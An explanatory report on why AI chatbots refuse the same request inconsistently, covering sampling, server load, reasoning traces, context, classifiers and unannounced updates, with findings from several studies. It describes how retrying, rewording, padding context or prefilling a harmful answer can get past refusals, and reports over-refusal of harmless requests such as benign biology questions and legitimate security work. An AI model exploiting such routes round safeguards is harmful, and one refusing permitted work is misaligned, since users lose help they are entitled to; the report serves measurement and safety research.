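# Predictable refusals in AI systems: consistency, user behaviour and hidden thresholds

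## What a refusal boundary is and what makes it predictable

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that could help someone do harm, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. They often add filters that block more requests. The refusal boundary divides the requests a system answers from those it refuses.

Most arguments about refusals concern where the boundary should lie. Some people complain of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, and others of dangerous answers that systems fail to withhold. Predictability is a separate matter, because two systems can refuse equally often while one gives the same decision every time and the other varies by chance, with phrasing or from week to week. A developer could therefore try to make the boundary steadier and clearer without making it stricter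 or looser. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how ordinary users respond to an erratic boundary and how attackers respond to a steady one.

### Where a refusal comes from

Some refusals are behaviour the model learned in training, and these are easiest to see when the filters are off. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's test of Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models. The model still declined some legitimate security work. In one case it found several serious memory bugs, confirmed that they were real, and then refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them.

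Other refusals come from a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them. The user does not always see a refusal when this happens. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, as a fallback. Fable 5 has refused, but the user still gets an answer, possibly a worse one.

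The share of refusals that comes from each layer varies widely between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test suites to six models. On Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refused prompts never reached the model. The makers of the test suites had labelled 517 of the 794 stopped prompts benign. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals, and two smaller models had no classifier stops. A single "refusal rate" for Opus 5 thus combines two mechanisms, and training the model to be more consistent would not affect the half that the classifier decides.

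### Refusal probability

Suppose someone sends exactly the same request, *x*, to a system many times under fixed settings. The refusal probability *p*(*x*) is the share of those runs that end in refusal. The system always answers a request with *p* = 0, always refuses one with *p* = 1, and refuses one with *p* = 0.5 about half the time.

"Fixed settings" include the model version, the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. They can also include the user's record. OpenAI warns on a help page that a high volume of recent requests flagged as risky can trigger additional checks on every request from an account, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. Two accounts may therefore face different checks on the same prompt, even on the same day.

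Researchers sometimes define refusal probability differently. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) lists stock phrases, such as "I cannot", and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to generating each one. This method needs no repeated runs, but it misses refusals that use other wording and counts replies that open with an apology and then help. Jordan's data suggest that such errors are substantial. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges who read the replies put it at 20.9%. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave the lower rate, 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. The share of actual runs that end in refusal is the safer definition, though it still leaves open how to count a reply that gives half of what the user wanted.

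The boundary is the region where *p* moves from near 0 to near 1, and it can be narrow or wide. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Most prompts were refused consistently, but a smaller group got mixed responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen examined most closely, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed for 89.3% of the copyright-related prompts and for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen sorted the topics by keyword, so the categories are rough, but it makes sense that a boundary would be widest where people disagree about what counts as harm.

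In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) reports that practically no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. This gap is largely arithmetic, because Gondil tried each request in only about three versions, and with three tries the rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the region is almost empty, or that transitions are sharp, as Gondil concludes.

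### Four kinds of predictability

Repeatability is how consistently the same request gets the same decision across runs. Larsen's index for it is the count of the most common decision divided by the number of runs. If the only possible decisions are "refuse" and "answer", the index is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of runs that end in refusal. It ranges from 0.5, when the runs split evenly, to 1, when they all give the same decision.

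Paraphrase consistency is how far requests with the same meaning but different wording get the same decision. A system can have perfect repeatability and still fail here if it always answers one phrasing and always refuses another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, define the failure as a pair of prompts, one accepted and one rejected, whose similarity in meaning exceeds a set threshold. They built about 10,000 prompts, mostly harmless in intent, in clusters of paraphrases and scored each refusal against its nearest accepted neighbours. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.88% of Mistral's refusals passed the cut-off for severe confusion, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's. The score is indirect because it is based on how differently the model processes the two wordings, so the hundredfold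 gap is not a literal measure of the difference in consistency. The result does show that models with nearly equal refusal rates can differ widely in how consistently they treat paraphrases.

A refusal boundary is stable over time if *p*(*x*) stays the same from month to month. Developers change the boundary deliberately, often for good reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier and reported in August 2026 that the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Few users asking about their lab results would want the old boundary back, but anyone who had learned it had to learn the new one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the description should change as the company learns, without becoming "an unstable moving target".

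The last property, legibility, is how well a user can foresee what the system will refuse and understand why. OpenAI's test for it is whether people can "form accurate expectations about behavior" and point to a text when something surprises them. Publishing a rule is not enough to pass that test. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and where they depart from it, a careful reader will form the wrong expectations. A system can also help users understand a refusal after it happens. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal notice with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, although both fields are empty when the refusal fits no named category.

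How well anyone can predict a system's refusals depends on how consistently it refuses. If a system refuses a request with probability *p*, even a forecaster who knows *p* exactly can predict a single run correctly with a probability of at most *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. At *p* = 0.5, no explanation can make the prediction better than chance. Gondil's experiment fits this. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time overall, but only 78 to 79% on requests that it refused inconsistently.

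### Strictness and correctness

None of these four properties determines a system's strictness (how much it refuses) or its correctness (whether it refuses the right things). A system that refuses every request scores perfectly on all four, even though it is useless.

Strictness varies a great deal between models. *PowerBench* (2026), a test built on requests that would shift power, found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2% across 24 models. But a refusal rate alone cannot show whether the stricter model is more discerning or merely more reluctant. To separate the two, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

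*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The separation, *d′*, measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it represents correctness. The threshold, *c*, measures strictness, and a lower *c* means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to requests that never mention a picture. With the picture, one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and 96.8% of harmful ones, up from 90.1%. Someone who tested only the harmful requests would have called this a safety improvement. When these rates are put into the formulas, the threshold falls from about −0.52 to −1.25, which means the model became much stricter, while the separation between harmful and harmless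 requests gets slightly worse, from about 1.5 to 1.2.

Clearer instructions can have a similar effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the operator's standing instructions to 13 models, from vague ones ("prioritize safety") to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases. The more explicit instructions made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. An operator who writes clearer rules to make refusals more predictable may therefore also make the boundary stricter, and should measure both predictability and strictness.

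### Three systems that refuse half

Three imaginary AI systems receive the same ten borderline questions about household chemicals and medicines. Published follows a rule that its operator has posted, which is to refuse any question that asks for a quantity, and five of the ten do. Secret also refuses five, by a fixed rule that its operator keeps private. Coin decides by tossing a fair coin each time a question arrives, so on average it refuses half. Published and Secret apply their rules to the meaning of a question, whatever its wording, and no operator changes anything.

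| | Published | Secret | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*x*) | 1 for five questions, 0 for five | 1 for five questions, 0 for five | 0.5 for all ten |
| Repeatability | Full | Full | None beyond chance |
| Paraphrase consistency | Full | Full | None beyond chance |
| Stability over time | Full | Full | The odds never change, though the outcomes do |
| Legibility | High | Low at first | Users can know the odds but never the outcome |
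| Strictness | Half refused | Half refused | Half refused, on average |
| Correctness | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule, and outsiders cannot inspect it | Chance: harmful and harmless questions fare alike |

A conventional evaluation that reported only refusal rates would rank the three systems as equals, but their refusals leave users in different positions. Someone whom Published has refused can drop the request for a quantity or go elsewhere, but resending the same question won't help. Resending won't help with Secret either, but the user can learn that only by trying, and has to guess which change might help. Resending does work with Coin, where three attempts at any question will produce an answer seven times out of eight.

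Secret may do better than Published if quantities have little to do with what makes these questions dangerous, because Published would then consistently refuse the wrong five.

### The case for a steadier line, and the case against

The thesis that an erratic boundary teaches people to probe it can be laid out as a chain of premises:

1. Refusals vary. The same request, or the same request in other words, gets different decisions.
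2. Users notice.
3. Variation rewards retrying, because someone who asks again sometimes gets the answer.
4. Rewarded retrying becomes a habit, which people then bring to requests that the system refuses for good reason.
5. A steadier line would reduce the habit.

The premises are not equally well supported. The first has direct support, since Larsen saw the decision change at least once on 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. The second has at least one clear case. Cloudflare's engineers watched Mythos Preview refuse to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agree after they changed something irrelevant in the surrounding setup, although the code was the same. But they were specialists running the model at scale, and someone who asks a chatbot one question a day may never see the inconsistency.

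The companies' own advice gives the third premise some unintended support. When a classifier blocks a Fable message and automatic switching is off, Anthropic lists editing the message and retrying on the same model among the user's options. OpenAI's help page states that "Changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed", but also advises people with an allowed request to try again with a narrower scope. These two statements are compatible because the system can block a request that the policy allows, and those are the cases in which retrying helps. Users benefit from resending an identical message when repeatability is poor, and from rewording it when paraphrase consistency is poor. A developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

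The fourth and fifth premises are claims about people, so measuring models cannot establish them. The fifth also does not follow from the other four, because a person who meets a completely consistent refusal might give up or might make a more ingenious attempt.

The opposing view is that a clear, fixed boundary is easier to map and so easier to evade, which means that making it predictable benefits the wrong people. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. If the boundary is steady, every reply is reliable information about where it lies, whereas a noisy boundary forces the attacker to repeat each probe to learn the same thing. A refusal that states its reason reveals more, and the attacker can then look for a request that falls just on the answered side and still serves the harmful purpose. WinBuzzer (2026), a technology news site, noted that the notices Fable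 5 shows when it switches models give researchers a cleaner signal but also help adversarial users learn where the classifier intervenes. Anthropic evidently takes mass probing seriously. It charges for some refusals on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including those from its biology classifier, even when the user has received no output. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The two views mostly concern different properties, so they conflict less than they seem to. The thesis depends on repeatability and paraphrase consistency, because these determine whether trying again is worthwhile. The rival view's strongest objection concerns legibility, and an operator can withhold the rule, as Secret does, while keeping every decision consistent. The views do conflict over randomness. An operator who adds noise to confuse someone mapping the boundary also makes the system slightly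 more like Coin, which eventually answers a user who keeps resending the same request.

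## Why the same request is sometimes answered and sometimes refused

Coin refuses at random because its operator decided it should. Real chatbots behave a little like Coin even though nobody decided they should, partly because of how language models write and partly because the system processes much more than the request a user types.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token it knows a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature, *T*, controls the conversion:

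*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a reply has only two plausible opening tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the reply opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and to above 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

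One unlucky draw among hundreds can matter because a model often continues in the direction set by its opening words instead of correcting itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of Llama 2 7B with no safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Safety-trained models almost never answered these instructions, but once the researchers had written enough of a harmful answer for them, they continued it more than half the time.

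Training gives the first few tokens of a reply much of the influence over whether the model refuses, for two reasons. People who write example refusals almost never start to help and then stop, so the model sees few cases of recovery. Also, once a reply has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives this second reason and finds that training mostly changes the opening. Llama 2 is an old model, and Qi and colleagues showed that training on replies that start badly and then turn back makes refusals sturdier. Still, wherever the first few tokens mostly decide the outcome, a model that is about equally likely to open with a refusal or an answer is about equally likely to refuse or answer the request.

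The user sees only one reply and cannot tell that the opposite reply was nearly as likely. A developer can reduce the effect by lowering the temperature. In Larsen's tests, 19.4% of prompts got mixed decisions at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. A lower temperature also makes the writing less varied, and it makes decisions more consistent but not better. If "Sure" is slightly more likely than "Sorry" on a dangerous request, temperature 0 makes the model give the harmful answer consistently instead of occasionally.

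Companies that build products on other companies' models increasingly can't choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a developer sets, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed.

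### Server load

A model can respond differently to the same request even at temperature 0, a setting that removes random sampling and so should make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,230 if the 4s are added one at a time, because each is rounded away. It comes to 1,240 if the two 4s are added together first. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. Usually this changes nothing, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores,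 it can change which one the model picks, and the replies diverge from there.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Such a late split is mildly reassuring about refusals, because rounding can reverse a decision made in the opening words only if the possible openings are almost equally likely. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often this happens in three small models. Automatic scoring found that different batch conditions changed 0.51% of decisions on safety prompts. Kadadekar then checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real.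 The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the program had counted as an answer. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, though that figure depends on one person's judgment.

Across 15 models the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, but those figures come from automatic scoring alone and are probably too high. Some of Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0 may also be scoring error. The models whose wording changed most with batch conditions also changed most in their refusals, so checking for wording changes is an easy way for a developer to find models with unstable refusals.

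Engineers can eliminate this source of variation, at least on the systems tested so far, by writing the underlying routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such routines, all 1,000 Feynman replies came out identical. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed with batch conditions and saw 22 decisions flip under the standard routines and none under the new ones. The new routines are slower. In a trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with Thinking Machines' first version and 42 after some improvement.

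Users can't see or choose the server's load. But the effect is only a fraction of a percent, so a company would struggle to justify a 60% longer wait on the grounds of refusals alone. Kadadekar thinks developers should worry first about quantization, because it shifts safety behaviour much more than batching does. Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. A company that quietly switches to a quantized version of a model may change which requests the model refuses without retraining it.

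### Reasoning before the reply

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before they reply. The decision to refuse can then form anywhere in the trace, not only at the first word of the answer. Because the model samples the trace token by token, two runs of the same request can reach opposite conclusions.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, separated the randomness in the reasoning from the randomness in the reply. They gave 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models. For each prompt, a model wrote five reasoning traces and then five replies per trace, so most prompts had 25 replies. Another model scored every reply from 0, a refusal, to 1, a full and specific answer. They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt, which can be at most 0.5 (half the replies scoring 0 and half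 scoring 1), with the standard deviation among replies that shared a trace. If the trace had no influence on the decision, fixing it should make little difference to the standard deviation.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all replies to a prompt | Spread among replies that share a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
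| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Part of this drop would occur anyway, because five scores tend to show less spread than 25 drawn from the same pool. If one reply out of 25 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the overall spread would be about 0.20 and the average spread within a trace would be 0.08, even if the trace had no effect. The averages therefore somewhat overstate the effect for the first three models.

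Yamaguchi and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be prohibited. The model wrote five reasoning traces, and the researchers generated ten replies from each. Two traces led to nearly full answers every time, and three led to refusals every time. The researchers picked this prompt because its outcomes varied so much, so it shows that such a split can happen but gives little indication of how often.

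They also looked for the point in the trace where the outcome is settled. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, it was often the first sentence. On a request for instructions on identity theft, traces that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" had an average score of 0.98 over 15 runs, while those that opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" scored 0.00. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the other DeepSeek model. In these examples, the models tended to comply when the opening presented the task as their own and refuse when it mentioned someone asking, but other openings fit that pattern only loosely.

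The outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety policies, whereas the DeepSeek models had learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may copy the form of deliberation without much of its function, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison can't confirm this. GPT-OSS-20B is also steadier partly because it is strict, since a model that refuses most requests has less room to vary.

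Users can rarely check the reasoning that led to an answer or a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, states that a classifier blocks requests to repeat the model's reasoning word for word, to stop people from extracting it, although users may still ask why the model did something. The developer's options are also limited. No one can fix a trace in advance for a request that has not arrived, and switching the reasoning off would lose the better performance on hard problems that it is there to provide. A long trace also contains many more near-ties between possible next words, where rounding differences caused by server load can change which word is chosen before the model reaches its decision.

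### Context that has nothing to do with the harm

So far the model's input has stayed the same. In ordinary use it rarely does, even when the request is identical, because the input also includes earlier messages, files and details of the working environment.

Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. The model refused a security task but later accepted it, when the code was the same and only an unrelated part of the project's setup had changed. Whether it refused to write an exploit also depended on how the engineers worded the request.

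The first case is limited evidence about the effect of context, because Cloudflare does not name the change or report repeated attempts before and after it, and its engineers also saw identical requests produce different outcomes from run to run. The new environment may have changed the model's decision, or the second attempt may have differed by chance. The case does show that the variation came from the model itself, because this copy ran without Anthropic's public safeguards. Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any public version would need additional safeguards. Those safeguards might block both versions of a request and so hide the inconsistency from users, but they can also add inconsistency.

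In controlled tests, irrelevant context changed how often some AI models refused, but the effect on one model did not predict the effect on another. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a job in several steps) and padded the instructions with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at around 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks with or without padding.

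Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks also fell by half under the same padding. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports their suspicion with results on harmless questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku declined none of them with a context of 2,000 tokens and 89.6% with 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% with 512,000. A model may decline to answer simply because it fails to keep track of a long document, and to the user this looks the same as a refusal on principle.

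Users can read what they typed, but they have no reason to suspect that it affects whether a request is refused. With agents, much of the context comes from tools, and the user may never look at it. A developer can trim the context or start each task afresh, but this may remove information the task needs.

### Classifiers that read everything

Safety classifiers are another way surrounding text can change the outcome. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and these cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback to a weaker model. A request to summarise a folder might trigger one because of a single document inside it, and a question that relies on a web search may be treated differently next week because the search returns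 different pages.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through the moderation classifier that OpenAI offers to developers. It flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence. One flagged passage was a biographical account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The flag is not an obvious mistake, because the passage does, in a sense, contain violence. But if an assistant with such a filter opened that page during a search, the filter could react to it whatever the user had asked.

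A flagged request can also change how later, harmless questions are treated. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, and the same safeguard may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Blocks can also occur partway through a reply. When such a block depends on what the model has written so far, even a perfectly consistent classifier can block one attempt and allow another, because the model's wording varies from run to run.

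This source is easier for the user to see than the others. Anthropic displays a notice when the model switches and labels each reply with the model that wrote it, though the user may still have to guess which passage triggered the switch. Anthropic could make the outcome more predictable by checking only what the user types, but then an attacker could put the harmful request in a file. Instead it is retuning the classifiers to reduce false positives and considering what it calls trust signals from each account. Using these signals may well make decisions fairer, but like OpenAI's account-level checks, it makes the outcome depend on things the user can't see.

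### Updates that nobody announces

The factors above can all vary within an afternoon, but the system itself also changes over months. Dai and colleagues built a tool called AI Watchman to detect these changes. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of the same Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. Because the pages never changed, any change in the results had to come from the system or from chance.

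In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators were then passing a bill on abortion medication, but they present the connection as speculation. GPT-5's rise to 20% consisted of two pages, so the percentages can make the changes sound larger than they were.

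Chance could plausibly explain numbers this small, so the researchers ran several pages another 100 times each on GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It explicitly refused "Abortion", one of the newly refused pages, 88 times, and in the other 12 runs it failed to repeat the text but didn't say it was refusing. If the model had always behaved this way, it would be very unlikely to have repeated the page in earlier rounds, so its behaviour probably did change. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 had never refused it in the regular checks but refused it in 75 of the 100 reruns. A page with that refusal rate will still avoid refusal in about one check in four, so a single check every two weeks can't distinguish a shift in the boundary from chance. The Israel figures rest on single checks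 of this kind, so they are weaker evidence than the abortion figures.

Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 5.55% of the pages only some of the time, compared with 1.99% for GPT-5 and 0.22% for DeepSeek in English. DeepSeek's consistency did not mean it had good judgement, since it refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

Users have almost no way to see this drift unless they keep records, and the reasons given in refusals are a poor guide to it. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model had repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than some it refused as too long. A developer could stop the drift by freezing a version, including its filters, but that would also preserve its mistakes. Under such a policy, Fable 5 would still be blocking almost every biology question. Announcing changes has far fewer drawbacks.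 OpenAI had said publicly that GPT-5 would refuse less often than its earlier models, which AI Watchman confirmed, but it gave no notice of the shifts on individual topics.

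## How often repeated runs disagree, and what retrying yields

Random word choice, server load and long reasoning traces can make a system respond differently to the same request on different runs. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how many times someone is willing to repeat the request.

### Larsen's test of four small models

Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* tested four open models on 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larsen sent the requests as written, with no tricks to get around the models' training. Each model received each request five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, producing 70,080 replies in total. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats or warnings, or full compliance.

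Larsen calls the repeatability index described earlier the Safety Stability Index. A request with 17 refusals, 2 partial answers and 1 full answer scores 17/20, or 0.85. With three labels, the lowest possible score is about a third. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. The flip rate, a cruder measure, is the share of requests that receive more than one label across the runs.

| Model | Mean index | Flip rate | Unstable requests | Replies that refuse |
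|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

About three quarters of the requests got the same label on all 20 runs. Qwen 3 refused most often and had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused least often and had the lowest, but four models are too few to show a general pattern.

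Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the number of runs. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each run will show a flip in about 23% of five-run tests and 64% of 20-run tests, even though the model is the same. The next table has lower figures than the last one because it counts only the five runs at each temperature.

| Flip rate over five runs, by temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
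|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would make Llama's replies noticeably more consistent but would have no effect on the consistency of Qwen 3's. Higher temperatures didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, and Larsen suspects this is because those replies were less coherent.

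Most of the instability on Llama 3.1 8B came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen looked more closely at this model, using a different judge, and found about 125 unstable requests, of which about 100 were about copyright. The 112 copyright requests had a mean index of 0.568, and the model complied fully on 45.9% of the runs. Hacking requests were steadier, though 22% of those 118 were still unstable. The counts are approximate because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the unstable requests about copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to slightly more than the total. Even so, the headline figure is less alarming than it would be if most of the unstable requests were about weapons.

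### Judge errors and partial answers

A flip can come from the judge as well as from the model. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1%. Most of the replies were refusals, however, so two judges handing out labels at random, each in its usual proportions, would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

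κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

By convention, 0.62 counts as substantial agreement, but the judges agreed much less on the replies that matter most for safety. Of the 2,915 replies that Claude labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417 and labelled 940 as refusals. Larsen had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

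When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate on these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen notes that the filter may also remove replies that really were borderline, so the drop isn't a measure of judge error. Identical replies isolate judge error better. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text on all five runs for 154 requests, yet the Claude judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama, it did so for only 1 of 643 such requests.

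The flip rate is especially sensitive to such errors because one wrong label in 20 is enough to count as a flip. If a judge mislabelled 1% of replies at random, about 18% of perfectly steady requests would appear to flip. The stability index is less sensitive, since one wrong label only lowers such a request's score from 1 to 0.95.

Many of the real flips are not safety failures either. A model might refuse a request on one run and give some general information with a warning on the next, which is inconsistent but doesn't necessarily reveal anything dangerous. Larsen measured the effect of partial answers by reducing the three labels to two. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%, so more than half of the requests that flipped never got a full answer in 20 runs. The 24.9% figure is the relevant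 one for repeatability, with some allowance for judge error. The 11.4% figure is more relevant to safety, although a partial answer can sometimes be harmful too.

### How many runs a verdict needs

Most safety tests send each request once. Larsen tested how often this misleads by drawing small samples, across temperatures, from the 20 runs on Llama 3.1 8B and checking whether the most common label in each sample matched the most common label overall. One run matched for 92.5% of requests, three runs for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. At temperature 0 alone, one run matched the most common label across five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

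Larsen therefore recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is sensible advice for finding out what a model usually does, but taking the majority result can hide a serious problem. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 12 of 20 runs would be counted as refusing, even though it answered in the other 8.

### The leading models of 2026

No comparable study of the leading models of 2026 seems to be public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's own tests. Its summary covers how harmless the replies to harmful requests were and how often the model refused benign ones, but not how often repeated runs of the same request disagreed. Several outside researchers did repeat their requests, though mostly for other purposes.

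Jordan took harmless requests that each model had refused once and sent them four more times. On Opus 5, 10.1% got a mixture of refusals and answers. Across the six models, the share ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on the rule for handling replies on which two judges disagree. Under the most permissive rule, all six models were between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan treats the figures as orders of magnitude and warns against ranking the models by them. Jordan left out requests that a classifier had blocked, so the figures cover only the models' own refusals.

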